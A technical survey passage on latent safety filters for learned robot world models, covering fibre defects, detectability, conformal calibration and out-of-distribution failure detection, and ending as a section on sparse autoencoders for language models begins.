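The *fibre* of a latent state is the set of concrete states that the encoder maps to it. If an encoder keeps only a car's position, each fibre pairs one position with every possible speed.

A latent safety filter computes its verdict from the latent state and the proposed action. If the encoder maps two concrete states to the same latent state, the filter gives both the same verdict for the same action. Suppose the encoder discards speed, and a slow car can still brake in time but a fast one at the same position can't. The filter is then wrong about one of them, and a better classifier or a more accurate V doesn't fix this.

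### A perfect model that always reports "safe"

One might hope that missing information would at least show up as prediction errors. Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, construct a system in which it doesn't. The state has two variables, which change at the rates

x₁′ = u + c·x₂

x₂′ = b·x₁ − a·x₂,

where u is the action. The encoder keeps only x₁, so z = x₁ and x₂ is hidden. With one choice of constant, true safety is

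h = 1 − x₁ − 0.5x₂,

and the system is safe as long as h is at least 0.

Now let c = 0, so that x₂ has no effect on x₁, and let a = −1. Let the policy always choose u = 0, and start the system at x₁ = 0. Then x₁ stays at 0, and x₂ grows exponentially as its starting value times e^t. The latent model z′ = u is exact, so its error ε is 0. The barrier φ(z) = 1 − z meets the barrier condition and stays at 1.

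| Time | Latent state | Barrier | True safety if x₂ starts at 0 | True safety if x₂ starts at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.995 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1.02 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −109 |

No other function of z would do better. A certificate must never overstate safety, so its value at z can't exceed the true safety of any reachable state that encodes to z. The reachable states that encode to z = 0 include some with h arbitrarily far below zero, so no finite value is low enough. Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian's method would remain sound here, but it would mark every latent cell unsafe. Its set-valued latent dynamics wouldn't help, because z has only one possible next value.

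### Why no monitor can detect the failure

Suppose an engineer adds a monitor that can perform any calculation on the full history of latent states and actions. In both runs in the table, the latent state and the action are always 0, so the monitor gives identical outputs. It therefore either raises a false alarm in the safe run or misses the failure in the other run.

This proof covers monitors with unlimited memory and neural networks of any size. It also covers the obvious check, which compares the predicted and observed motion of z, because the difference is exactly 0 in both runs. A monitor that makes random choices raises the alarm with the same probability in each run. The proof doesn't cover a monitor with its own sensor for x₂.

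### Three conditions that rule out a certificate

No guarantee is possible in this example because the hidden variable is unstable and leaves no trace in the latent states, and safety falls without limit as the variable grows. If any one of these three conditions is removed, some kind of guarantee becomes possible again.

Suppose x₂ does affect how z changes, with c = 0.01. Then z′ = u + 0.01x₂, so anyone who can measure z′ can compute x₂ = 100(z′ − u). This calculation multiplies measurement errors by 100, and it requires a record of how z changes, because a single latent state still doesn't determine x₂.

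If a is positive, x₂ is stable. Mootz and colleagues work through a case with b = 1, c = 0 and x₁ fixed at 0.5. In this case, x₂ starts between −0.5 and 0.8 and then tends towards 0.5/a. The latent barrier stays at 0.5 whatever the value of a.

| a | Upper limit of x₂ | Barrier | Worst true safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 1.25 | 0.5 | −0.125 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 0.5 | −2 |
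| 0 | none | 0.5 | no lower limit |

For every positive a, lowering the barrier by a fixed amount makes it a valid certificate. Without that correction, the barrier wrongly indicates safety whenever a is below 0.5. At a = 0, x₂ grows steadily, so no correction is large enough.

Finally, suppose the damage from x₂ levels off, so that h = 1 − x₁ − 0.5·tanh(x₂). Since tanh never exceeds 1, x₂ can grow forever without lowering h by more than 0.5. The function φ(z) = 0.5 − z is then a certificate, although it excludes some safe states.

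### What a small model error guarantees

Lutkus, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees*, worked out how a barrier for a latent model can protect the concrete system. Let f be the concrete system's rule under a fixed policy, E the encoder and g the latent model. In discrete time, the model is *forward-conjugate* with error ε if

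|E(f(x)) − g(E(x))| ≤ ε

for every state x in a stated region. The comparison is the same as in DeepMDP's transition loss, but the bound has to hold at every state instead of on average. *Backward conjugacy* makes the comparison among concrete states instead, so a decoded prediction must be within ε of the real next state. All states on one fibre share a prediction, so their real next states must then lie within 2ε of one another. The continuous-time versions compare rates of change. The two-variable system passes the forward test with ε = 0, but it fails the backward test because x₂ changes at a rate the latent model can't supply.

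Either condition is enough for the barrier theorem. In the forward case, let L be the Lipschitz constant of φ. A model error of ε can then make φ fall faster than planned by at most Lε, so along real runs

φ′ ≥ −kφ − Lε.

When φ reaches −Lε/k, the right-hand side is 0, so φ can't fall further. The policy keeps correcting the state, so the margin Lε/k doesn't grow with time, unlike the error bounds for long simulated runs.

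Lutkus and colleagues demonstrate this with two vehicles that must stay at least 4.5 units apart. Their encoder reduces six numbers to three, which give the vehicles' relative position and the controlled vehicle's heading. Unmodelled effects can change the relative position at a rate of up to 1, so ε = 1. With L = 1 and k = 2, the margin is 0.5, so they design the barrier for a distance of 5. In simulation, the vehicles keep the required distance even when the disturbance always pushes them together.

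The theorem also requires that no unsafe concrete state maps into the region that φ protects, including the margin. In the two-variable example, every fibre contains an unsafe state, so the theorem correctly gives no guarantee. The condition is easy to check for the vehicles, because safety depends only on their relative position and Lutkus and colleagues chose an encoder that keeps it. It is hard to check for a learned encoder.

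### A second margin for differences within a fibre

Mootz and colleagues turn that condition into a number. They choose a reference state on each fibre and require that φ never exceed the true safety of the reference state. The *fibre defect* Δ is the largest amount by which any reachable state on a fibre is less safe than the reference. If a run starts with φ at or above −Lε/k, then at all later times

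h(x) ≥ φ(E(x)) − Δ ≥ −(Lε/k + Δ).

The first inequality follows from the definition of Δ and the second from the barrier theorem. The bound on the right is negative, so it only limits how far h can fall below 0. To guarantee that h stays at or above 0, the designer has to subtract both margins from the barrier and check that the lowered barrier still meets the barrier condition.

In the table above, take a = 0.8 and x₂ = 0 as the reference. Its true safety is 0.5 and the worst reachable state's is 0.1, so Δ is 0.4. Because the model is exact, the guarantee is h ≥ 0.1, which is the best possible.

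Finding Δ usually requires knowledge of the hidden variables. If they start within V₀ of zero, differences between them shrink at a rate of at least a, and the visible variables push them at a rate of at most κ, then they stay within V₀ + κ/a of zero. In the example, V₀ = 0.8 and κ = 0.5, so the limit is 1.425. Two states on a fibre are then at most 2.85 apart, and since h changes by 0.5 per unit of x₂, Δ ≤ 1.43. This bound is over three times the true value and too large to prove anything with the barrier at 0.5.

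### Detectability

A system is *detectable* through an encoder if any difference between states that doesn't show up in the latent history dies away on its own. If an encoder discards the temperature of a cup of coffee, we still know it after a few hours, because coffee always ends up at room temperature. But if the encoder discards the lean of a pencil balanced on its tip, our uncertainty grows, because a tiny difference in the lean decides which way the pencil falls.

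Safety requires a little less than this. Bacteria in food left in a car multiply exponentially, but an encoder can ignore them if safety only means avoiding collisions. Mootz and colleagues call a system *safety-detectable* if no hidden, growing quantity affects safety. For linear systems, under some technical conditions, they prove that Δ is finite if the system is safety-detectable and that no continuous certificate exists if it isn't. Testing for safety-detectability requires only the system's matrices, so engineers could do it before they train a filter. But people who learn a world model from images usually don't have those matrices.

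Ordinary training doesn't guarantee detectability. *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* (Toso, LeCun and colleagues, 2026) considers a linear system with an unstable part and a stable part that evolves independently of it. If an encoder keeps only the stable part, its latent states are perfectly predictable. They can also satisfy the usual safeguard against collapse, which only requires them to follow a bell curve. The training loss can therefore reach its minimum even when the encoder has discarded the unstable part.

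Their remedy is to train the model to predict the robot's actions from the first and last latent states of a sequence. If it can do this perfectly in a linear system, and the training actions are varied enough, the encoder must have kept every direction in which actions can move the system over the length of the sequence. On a simulated pole-balancing task, this raised the success rate of a simple linear controller from 0% to 100% over ten trials. Two other planners succeeded in 90 to 100% of trials without the remedy, so the original encoder had already kept enough information to balance the pole.

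Lutkus, Lindemann and Tu (2026), in *Learning Stabilizing Latent Feedback Controllers via Multi-Step Backward Losses*, reach a similar conclusion in a different way. For linear systems, they prove that a model trained only to predict latent states can lose unstable motion, however far ahead it predicts. Training it to reconstruct the full state over enough future steps preserves that motion if the latent space is large enough. In their simulation of a 20-section flexible arm that must stand upright, the controller from the prediction-only model let the arm hit the ground within 0.46 seconds, while the controller from the reconstruction model brought it back upright. But the method learns from the full state, and reconstructing camera images instead can't recover information missing from those images.

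### The cartpole experiment

Mootz and colleagues also test their margins on a simulated cart that balances a pole as it moves along a track. The track extends 2 metres either side of the centre, and they measure safety as h = 1 − |p|/2, where p is the cart's position.

The first encoder is hand-made and keeps only the pole's angle and angular velocity. Without friction, the pole's motion depends on the force on the cart but not on the cart's position or velocity. Two runs that differ only in the cart's starting position and velocity therefore have identical latent histories. In one run, the cart starts at rest in the centre and leaves the track after 9.0 seconds. In the other, it starts 1.5 metres from the centre, already moving outwards, and leaves at the opposite end after 1.8 seconds.

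Mootz and colleagues then trained 60 small neural encoders to compress the four numbers of the state into two. Thirty plain encoders learned to predict their own latent motion and to imitate an expert controller. The other 30 also had to let a linear formula recover the cart's position. One plain encoder's controller ran the cart off the track, and they excluded that encoder. They call a bound usable if some range of cart positions remains after they subtract both margins from the barrier.

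| | Plain encoders | Encoders trained to keep the cart's position |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in recovered position | 0.139 m | 0.006 m |
| Average model error ε | 0.96 | 1.29 |
| Average margin for model error | 0.195 | 0.345 |
| Median fibre defect Δ | 0.803 | 0.032 |
| Encoders with a usable bound | 0 of 29 | 29 of 30 |

Model error can't be used to tell which encoders have a usable bound. It is higher on average for the better encoders, and the two groups' ranges overlap. Their ranges of fibre defects don't overlap. Since h is never more than 1, a typical plain encoder's two margins use up almost the entire barrier. For the other encoders, typical margins leave at most about 1.2 metres on either side of the centre.

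All of these numbers are estimates from sampled runs, and Mootz and colleagues say they are suitable for diagnosis but not certification. They estimate Δ by comparing visited states whose latent states are nearly equal and by searching along part of each fibre. This method can miss dangerous states or include unreachable ones. The number of encoders with a usable bound also depends on k, which was 4 in the table. At k = 1, only 3 of the 30 better encoders have a usable bound, and none of the plain encoders has one at any tested value of k.

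The experiment shows which encoders allow a proof, but not that the better encoders are safer to use, because 59 of the 60 controllers kept the cart on the track. The encoders also received the true state instead of images, and somebody had to know that the cart's position was what mattered.

### When the camera doesn't show the danger

Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, studied missing safety information on a real robot arm. In one task, the robot holds a pan of wax over a hotplate and must lift it before the wax exceeds 72°C. An ordinary camera doesn't show the temperature, so the robot can't tell whether the pan is already too hot, a problem they call an *estimation gap*. A filter trained on ordinary images failed to lift the pan in 17 of 20 trials, while one that also received infrared images always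 lifted it.

In the other task, the robot tilts an opaque bottle that may be empty or full of rice. The camera shows a spill clearly once it happens but gives no warning, which makes this a *prediction gap*. For more than half of the action sequences that caused a spill, the camera-only world model had estimated the probability of a spill at below 20%. A model that also used a touch sensor made that mistake once in 50 trials.

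In a simulated version of the hotplate task, a vehicle heats up on a hot disc but looks burnt only after it leaves. The camera-only filter learned to keep the vehicle on the disc, which avoided every image of a burnt vehicle but let the vehicle overheat.

Kim and colleagues propose a diagnostic for each gap. For estimation gaps, they estimate the *mutual information* between an observation and the safety label, which is how much the observation reduces uncertainty about the label. Dividing by the initial uncertainty gives a score from 0 to 1. For the wax, ordinary images scored 0.22 and infrared images 0.80. Accuracy differs much less, at 87% against 97%, because most of the images are safe. The score comes from a simple linear classifier on the encoder's output, so a low value can also mean that the encoder kept the information in a form the classifier can't use. Mootz and colleagues point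 out that the score also ignores whether the missing quantity grows or decays.

The test for prediction gaps checks whether the world model forecasts failure correctly when it predicts 16 steps without new observations. On the rice task, the camera-only model and the model with touch scored nearly the same, 0.988 and 0.991 out of 1. The difference is clear only in the cases where the two models disagreed, in which the model with touch was right about 75% of the time. Engineers can't make this comparison without the touch sensor.

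The remedy for the estimation gap uses the infrared camera only during training, when the world model receives ordinary images but must also reconstruct the infrared ones. The resulting filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials, but it intervened earlier and at less consistent temperatures than the filter with infrared input. Some of this imprecision is unavoidable because ordinary images still don't show the temperature.

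To address the prediction gap, conformal calibration on 50 recorded spills, with a target miss rate of δ = 0.12, lowers the predicted probability at which the filter intervenes. The threshold became 0.02 for the camera-only model and 0.24 for the model with touch. Both filters then allowed 14% of the full bottles to spill. With empty bottles, where pouring is harmless, the filter with touch allowed 60% of the pours and the camera-only filter allowed 18%. Calibration made the camera-only filter about as safe as the one with touch, but mostly by making it block pours.

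### When the camera shows it and the encoder drops it

An encoder that sees only an image gives the same output for any two situations that produce that image, so no new encoder can separate them. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) studies the more fixable case, in which the danger is visible. A planner steers a ball through a simulated maze with a block in a random place. The paper compares 600 pairs of scenes that differ only in where the block is, so that the same push is safe in one scene and causes a collision in the other.

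They test three encoders, and set each filter's threshold so that about 2% of all dangerous actions get through.

| Encoder | Pairs told apart | Dangerous actions accepted when the block is the cause | Safe actions refused | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0% | 15% | 30% | 39% |
| World model also trained on safety labels | 10% | 12% | 32% | 32% |
| Separate encoder trained only on safety labels | 86% | 3% | 16% | 72% |

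The world model's encoder dropped the block completely, although the block is plainly visible in the images. The model already used the action-reconstruction remedy of Toso and colleagues, which preserves what the robot's actions can move. The ball can't move the block, which probably explains why the remedy didn't help.

The separate encoder keeps the block and leaves the planner unchanged. With its filter, the planner reaches as many goals as with no filter, and wall collisions fall from 37% to 6% of runs. The other two filters allow fewer wall collisions, at most 1%, but they often stop the ball before it gets far. Mootz and colleagues tested only one maze and one world model, and the separate encoder needs labelled examples of the danger. All three filters meet the same overall target of about 2%, so that figure alone doesn't show that one of them misses 15% of the dangers its encoder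 dropped.

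## Calibrating a learned model on held-out data

Mootz and colleagues set the thresholds for their maze filters with *conformal prediction*, which let them choose the 2% rate in advance. This statistical method uses a model's errors on held-out data to bound its next error. It needs neither the system's equations nor a Lipschitz constant, and it works even if the model is bad. But the next case has to resemble the held-out ones in a precise sense, and a robot that acts on its model's predictions can easily violate that condition.

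### Choosing a cutoff

Suppose a world model predicts where a robot's gripper will be one step from now, and an engineer wants an error bound that fails with probability at most δ = 0.1. The engineer sets aside 99 transitions not used in training and computes the model's error on each, called the *score*. Any measure that is larger for worse predictions can serve as the score. The engineer then sorts the 99 scores and takes the 90th smallest as the cutoff q. The next error will be at most q with probability at least 90%.

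With n held-out cases, q is the k-th smallest score, where k is (n + 1)(1 − δ) rounded up. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) show in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* that the bound holds for any model and any way of scoring, even when n is small. Suppose n is 99 and k is 90, and the new score is ranked together with the 99 old ones. If the new case is no different in kind from the others, it is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks, and its score is at most q when its rank is 90 or lower. The bound still holds for a poor model, but larger errors make q larger, and the bound may be too loose to use.

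"No different in kind" means the cases are *exchangeable*, so swapping any of them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are cards dealt from a shuffled deck, even though each card affects which ones can follow. Successive steps of a robot's run are generally not exchangeable, because each position depends on the one before.

If k is larger than n, there are too few held-out cases for any observed score to serve as the cutoff, and q has to be infinite. A finite bound with δ = 0.05 therefore needs at least 19 held-out cases.

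### An average over situations

The bound's failures can all occur in one kind of situation. Suppose a delivery robot makes 95% of its trips by day, and its model's error is below q on every day trip and above q on every night trip. The bound then holds on 95% of trips, as it should, but fails on every night trip. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) distinguishes *marginal coverage*, which has to hold only on average, from *conditional coverage*, which has to hold in each situation separately.

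For safety, we usually want conditional coverage. But according to *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019), earlier work showed that no method can guarantee it without assumptions about the distribution. A state with continuous coordinates practically never occurs twice, so a finite data set can't show the spread of errors at that exact state.

Angelopoulos and colleagues discuss a compromise that sorts situations into bins, such as day and night. If each bin has its own cutoff, it also needs its own held-out cases, so 20 bins at δ = 0.05 need at least 380 cases in total. Somebody also has to think of the right bins. In the maze, the dangers caused by the block would have needed their own bin.

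The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 99 cases and δ = 0.1, the true failure rate of a particular cutoff typically differs from 10% by about 3 percentage points. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter version that covers the cutoff actually obtained. To be 95% confident of a failure rate of at most 10%, an engineer with 1,000 cases has to calibrate at 6.1%, because the method subtracts √(ln 20/2000), or about 3.9 percentage points, from the 10% target.

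### From camera images to a safe plan

*Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) uses conformal prediction to plan robot movements from camera images. In the tasks with safety rules, an encoder compresses each image to 5 or 12 numbers. The latent state consists of these numbers and their change since the previous image, because a single image doesn't show speed. A second network predicts the next latent state from the current one and the action.

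The prediction error e is a list of numbers too, and some are usually much larger than others. Nath and colleagues therefore use half of the calibration data to estimate a matrix Σ that describes the typical size and direction of the errors. They score each error in the other half by

eᵀΣ⁻¹e,

which is its squared length relative to the typical error in that direction. The cutoff q then defines an ellipsoid of possible errors. If typical errors are 0.1 in one direction and 0.01 in another, a cutoff of 9 allows errors of up to 0.3 and 0.03. A badly estimated Σ doesn't invalidate the bound, because calibration rescales the ellipsoid until it contains enough of the held-out errors.

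A plan has T steps, and the error has to stay inside its ellipsoid at all of them. By the union bound, the chance of failure over the whole plan is at most δ if each step fails with probability at most δ/T. For a 5% chance of failure over 20 steps, each step is allowed 0.25%. The calibration then needs at least 399 cases, because the calibration cases and the new case must together number at least 1/0.0025 = 400. With exactly 399 cases, the cutoff is the largest score, so a single unusually large error determines the size of every ellipsoid. With 3,999 cases, the cutoff is the tenth largest score.

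Next, the planner approximates the network near its plan by a linear function and designs a feedback controller to correct deviations. It then computes how far an error at each step could push the latent state at every later step, and adds up these effects to get a region for each future step. Together, the regions form a *reachable tube*. The tube allows for every error in the ellipsoids, so by the theorem, the latent state stays inside it for the whole plan with probability at least 1 − δ.

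The planner accepts a plan only if its tube passes two further checks. The tube must stay inside an *in-distribution region*, an ellipsoid calibrated to contain about 90% of latent states like those in the calibration data. It must also pass a safety classifier, which gives higher scores to safer latent states. Nath and colleagues use held-out images of rule violations to set the classifier's threshold so that a new violation passes with probability at most δ.

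### The results in simulation

They tested the planner on 35 random start-goal pairs in each of three simulated tasks. In Reacher, a two-joint arm must keep one joint out of a range of angles. In Cube, an arm moves a cube while keeping its gripper below 9 cm. In Rope, two arms carry a rope over a bump. The last column shows results for a version of the planner that uses the classifier and the in-distribution region but no tubes.

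| Task | Safe | Goal reached | Both | Safe without tubes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Cube | 94% | 97% | 94% | 31% |
| Rope | 100% | 89% | 89% | 69% |

The tubes made a large difference on Cube and a smaller one on Rope. A latent safety filter of the kind Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy introduced was safe in every Reacher trial, but in only 37% of the Rope trials and none of the Cube trials. These samples are small, though, and even 35 safe runs out of 35 only show, with 95% confidence, that the failure probability is below about 8%. The group also tried the rope task on real robot arms, but with a planner that had no safety constraints.

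The theorem gives a weaker guarantee than readers might infer from the table. For Rope, the calibration used a failure level of 0.4. If that level applies to a whole ten-step plan, each step has a 4% allowance, and the union bound reaches 1 after 25 steps, making it vacuous, while the recorded runs average about 80 steps. If it applies to a single step, the bound is vacuous within one plan. Reacher and Cube used a level of 0.1, but the bound still becomes vacuous before a run of 100 steps ends.

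The theorem also covers only the tube. The classifier's errors have a separate failure probability, and the ellipsoids don't include the difference between the network and its linear approximation.

The paper describes the calibration data as held out, but its appendix says they come from the same expert runs used to train the models. If the networks were trained on those transitions, their errors on them are probably smaller than on new ones, which would make the ellipsoids too small. For Rope, the 40,000 transitions used to set the cutoff may also come from only about 500 runs, in which case they contain much less information than 40,000 independent transitions would.

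*Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) uses whole runs as calibration cases, so it requires only that runs, not steps, be exchangeable. A run's score is the largest score at any of its steps, so a single cutoff covers all the steps together. At δ = 0.05, this needs at least 19 runs, however long they are. For runs of 20 steps, that is 380 transitions, almost the same as the 399 above.

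### When the controller chooses the cases

Whole runs aren't exchangeable either if different policies produced them. The rope data, for example, come from random movements, but the planner's movements are not random. As Wang and colleagues note, the planner's search determines which parts of the learned dynamics matter most.

A planner's search can also get an unsafe plan past a well-calibrated check. Suppose a classifier passes 2% of unsafe plans drawn at random, and a planner tries 100 unsafe plans on which the classifier's mistakes are independent. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. If that plan also appears to be the fastest route to the goal, the planner will choose it.

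Nath and colleagues assume exchangeability and support the assumption by collecting varied calibration runs and keeping the tubes inside the in-distribution region. Staying in that region helps, but a controller can do so and still spend most of its time where the errors are largest.

Calibration becomes circular when other people react to the system's behavior. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues consider a car that calibrates its predictions of a pedestrian while driving slowly. The pedestrian is predictable, so the car needs a smaller safety distance and can drive more aggressively. But the pedestrian then behaves differently, and the old calibration no longer applies.

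They avoid this circularity by starting with a generous distance, such as 2 metres, and changing the policy in stages. After each stage they recalibrate the distance, then add the most that the next policy change could shift the pedestrian's path. If the calibrated distance is 0.8 metres and the change could shift the pedestrian by 0.3 metres, the next policy uses 1.1 metres. This restores the guarantee at every stage, provided that the first distance was safe and that they know Lipschitz constants for how the pedestrian reacts. No such constant exists if a tiny policy change can make the pedestrian suddenly run instead of wait.

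*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) instead starts from a policy whose risk is already acceptable. It limits how far a new policy's action probabilities may depart from the old policy's, and uses the old policy's data to calibrate that limit. The guarantee applies to the policy the method selects, but it still holds only on average over situations, and only if the mix of situations stays the same.

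### Predicted escapes from danger

World models can be especially misleading in situations missing from their training data. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, trained one on images of a simulated car that has to avoid two forbidden areas. The data never showed the car entering one of these areas. When they had the model predict a drive into that area, the predicted car jumped to a safe place outside it. A safety filter that relies on such predictions will classify the drive as safe.

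A check on the predicted latent state may miss this error, because the place where the car reappears looks familiar and only the transition is unfamiliar. Seo and colleagues compared several detectors in a test where the training data included no failures. A filter that measured familiarity from the latent state alone recognised 56% of the unsafe states, compared with 87% when the detector also used the action. The in-distribution region in *Pixels to Proofs* depends only on latent states, so it may also miss such jumps.

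Their own detector, part of a method called UNISafe, recognised 95%. It trains several networks to predict the next latent state and measures how much they disagree. Each network predicts a distribution, so the measure can separate disagreement from randomness that all the networks predict. If the disagreement exceeds a threshold, the filter treats the transition as a failure. The filter also learns to avoid states from which such a transition is inevitable, so it can intervene early.

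Conformal prediction sets the threshold, again treating each whole run as one case. In most new runs from the same distribution as the training data, only a small share of the steps will exceed the threshold. This limits false alarms on familiar transitions but doesn't bound how many unfamiliar ones the detector misses, because the calibration data contain none. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that they guarantee only this component, not the safety of the whole system.

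They also tested the filter on a simulated robot arm that has to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without toppling the top one.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Ordinary latent safety filter | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| UNISafe with total variance instead of disagreement | 54% | 18% | 28% |

The last filter doesn't separate ignorance from randomness, so it intervenes more often and prevents many runs from succeeding. The full method still fails in a fifth of the runs.

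Familiar situations can be dangerous too, if the same action sometimes turns out badly. When a robot slides a fried egg off a spatula, the egg may land properly or flip over, depending on how much oil is underneath. UNISafe considers the expected outcome, whereas Seo and Bajcsy train an opponent that changes the model's predictions for the worse, and penalize it for leaving a calibrated range of plausible outcomes. This reduced the failure rate from 22% to 2% for a simulated car pushed off course by random disturbances, and from 44% to 13% in safety-filter tests on a real robot arm.

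### Adapting to errors during operation

Networks trained on the same data can agree and still be wrong. In an example from *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026), a simulated car enters a slippery zone and moves 1.5 times as fast as in training. UNISafe's disagreement score hardly changes and stays below its threshold until the car hits an obstacle. Another method, ACoFi, compares the filter's safety estimate with the target used to train it. Its score stays at zero for several steps after the car enters the zone, because the estimate and the target both rely on the same wrong world model.

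Cao and Bansal's method, published in September 2026, compares the model with new observations instead. At each step, it measures the model's error as the distance between the predicted latent state and the one the encoder computes from the next image. It sets a radius around the next prediction based on recent errors, and the filter uses the lowest safety value it can find within that radius. While the predictions are accurate, the radius is small and the filter rarely intervenes. In the slippery zone, the errors and the radius grow, so the filter steers the car away in time.

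A rule called *adaptive conformal inference* sets the radius. If 20% of errors should exceed the radius, the method starts with the radius that contains 80% of recent errors. That percentage goes up by 4 points each time an error exceeds the radius and down by 1 each time an error fits. The adjustments balance when one error in five exceeds the radius. The guarantee doesn't require exchangeability, but it covers only the long-run average. After T steps, the share of errors outside the radius is within 17/T of the target, so after 100 steps it could still be 37%.

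Cao and Bansal also cap the radius, since a very large one would include latent states that don't correspond to anything real. They set the cap by ordinary conformal calibration on whole runs, which requires the exchangeability assumption again. With the settings from their simulated arm, the theorem guarantees with 95% probability that at most 47% of the errors in a run of 100 steps exceed the radius. Even a much lower share could include a large error at a critical step.

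The paper states that its method reacts to errors and gives no formal safety guarantee, and that the calibration data may not include the filter's recovery actions. Like any monitor of latent states, the filter can also miss errors in information the encoder has dropped.

The experimental results are better than one would expect from the theorem. On a simulated arm that places a globe on a shelf beside a vase, the method had the fewest failures under normal conditions. When Cao and Bansal changed the model's time step or delayed its images, UNISafe had fewer failures than the method but often stalled. They also replayed recorded movements on a real arm that throws a tomato into a bin. With camera images about two thirds of a second old, the method rescued twice as many of the failing throws as the best alternative.

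### What a poor encoder costs

A conformal bound holds for any encoder, even one that maps every image to the same point. A filter that receives only this point can't distinguish dangerous situations from safe ones, so it satisfies the bound by rejecting every action. A less extreme encoder also causes the filter to reject some safe actions, and Mootz and colleagues propose a way to measure how many.

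The method starts with recorded transitions, each labelled safe or dangerous by its outcome. It groups similar latent states and similar actions into cells. The *overlap* is the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains a dangerous one. For example, if 600 of 1,000 safe transitions are in cells with at least one dangerous transition, the overlap is 60%.

The overlap is the minimum share of safe transitions that a filter has to refuse if it makes one decision per cell and accepts no recorded danger. Let cell j contain a_j safe and b_j dangerous transitions. Wherever b_j is at least 1, the filter has to refuse the whole cell, including its a_j safe transitions. So it refuses at least

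(sum of a_j over cells with b_j ≥ 1) / (sum of a_j over all cells),

which is the overlap. A filter that refuses exactly these cells reaches the minimum.

The overlap depends heavily on how fine the cells are. If every transition had its own cell, the overlap would be 0 even for a useless encoder. More data tends to raise it, because one dangerous transition is enough to make an otherwise safe cell count toward it. The overlap is therefore useful only for comparing encoders on the same data with similarly fine cells.

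Mootz and colleagues computed it for the three encoders from the maze, dividing the latent states into 100 or 200 groups and the actions into nine. The table also shows how many safe actions a trained classifier refuses when it is calibrated to let through 0.2%, 2% or 20% of dangerous actions.

| Encoder | Overlap, 100 groups | Overlap, 200 groups | Refused at 0.2% | Refused at 2% | Refused at 20% |
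|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 96–97% | 84–86% | 67% | 30% | 4% |
| World model also trained on safety labels | 94–96% | 78–81% | 64% | 32% | 4% |
| Separate encoder trained only on safety labels | 44–46% | 37% | 28% | 16% | 4% |

At strict levels, the separate encoder's filter refuses at most about half as many safe actions as the other two. This advantage disappears at the 20% level, where all three filters accept many dangerous actions. The trained classifiers refuse far fewer actions than the overlap because they can separate cases within a cell and may accept some dangerous actions.

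A classifier can refuse many safe actions even when its input contains everything it needs. At the 2% level, a classifier that received the true state, including the block's position, refused 26% of safe actions, compared with 16% for the separate encoder. A high refusal rate therefore doesn't prove that an encoder has lost information, though a low rate does show that the classifier can use the encoder's information about the danger.

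The 2% rate applies to a single dangerous action, and a maze run can include up to 60 actions. If 30 of them were dangerous, the union bound on the probability of letting at least one through would be 60%. The calibration data also come from random actions, so the guarantee doesn't yet cover the actions a planner proposes. Mootz and colleagues leave that extension to future work.

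## Sparse autoencoders as a stand-in for a language model

In one respect, a language model is easier to study than a warehouse, because anyone who has its weights knows its exact equations and can run it on any text. But nobody can reason about billions of weights directly. Sparse autoencoders describe the model in terms of features, and the transfer claim is that the model would behave much the same if it used only those features.

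### From activations to features and back

A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. At each token it holds a list of numbers called the *activation*, which its layers update in turn. Llama-3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters that Meta released in 2024, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation.

A sparse autoencoder usually works on the activations at a single layer. Its encoder turns an activation h into a much longer list, with one number for each feature, and nearly all of these numbers are zero. Its decoder stores a direction d_j for each feature j and adds up the directions of the active features:

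ĥ = c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + c_m·d_m,

where c_j is the strength of feature j and m is the size of the dictionary. For example, take a tiny activation h = (3.0, 4.2) and a feature with direction (0.6, 0.8). At strength 5.16, this feature alone gives ĥ = (3.10, 4.13), which misses h by 0.12.

Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to make the squared distance |h − ĥ|² small over a large sample of activations. A small distance alone is not useful, because a dictionary with more features than the activation has numbers can reproduce any activation. So training also limits how many features are active at once. Some autoencoders add a penalty proportional to the sum of the feature strengths, and others keep only the k strongest features.

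Some *reconstruction error*, h − ĥ, always remains. Its size doesn't show how much it matters, since a large error in one direction may have little effect on the later layers while a small one in another has a large effect. The natural test is to replace h with ĥ in the model and run the remaining layers as usual. This patched model is the abstraction, and the original language model is the concrete system. The patched model is no smaller than the original, but everything that reaches the later layers passes through a few features per token.

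### A bound from three measurements

In *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) use the patched model to bound the original model's average prediction loss. The loss on a token is −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Llama-3-8B has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so guessing uniformly gives a loss of 16.97 bits. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal count any bound above that as vacuous.

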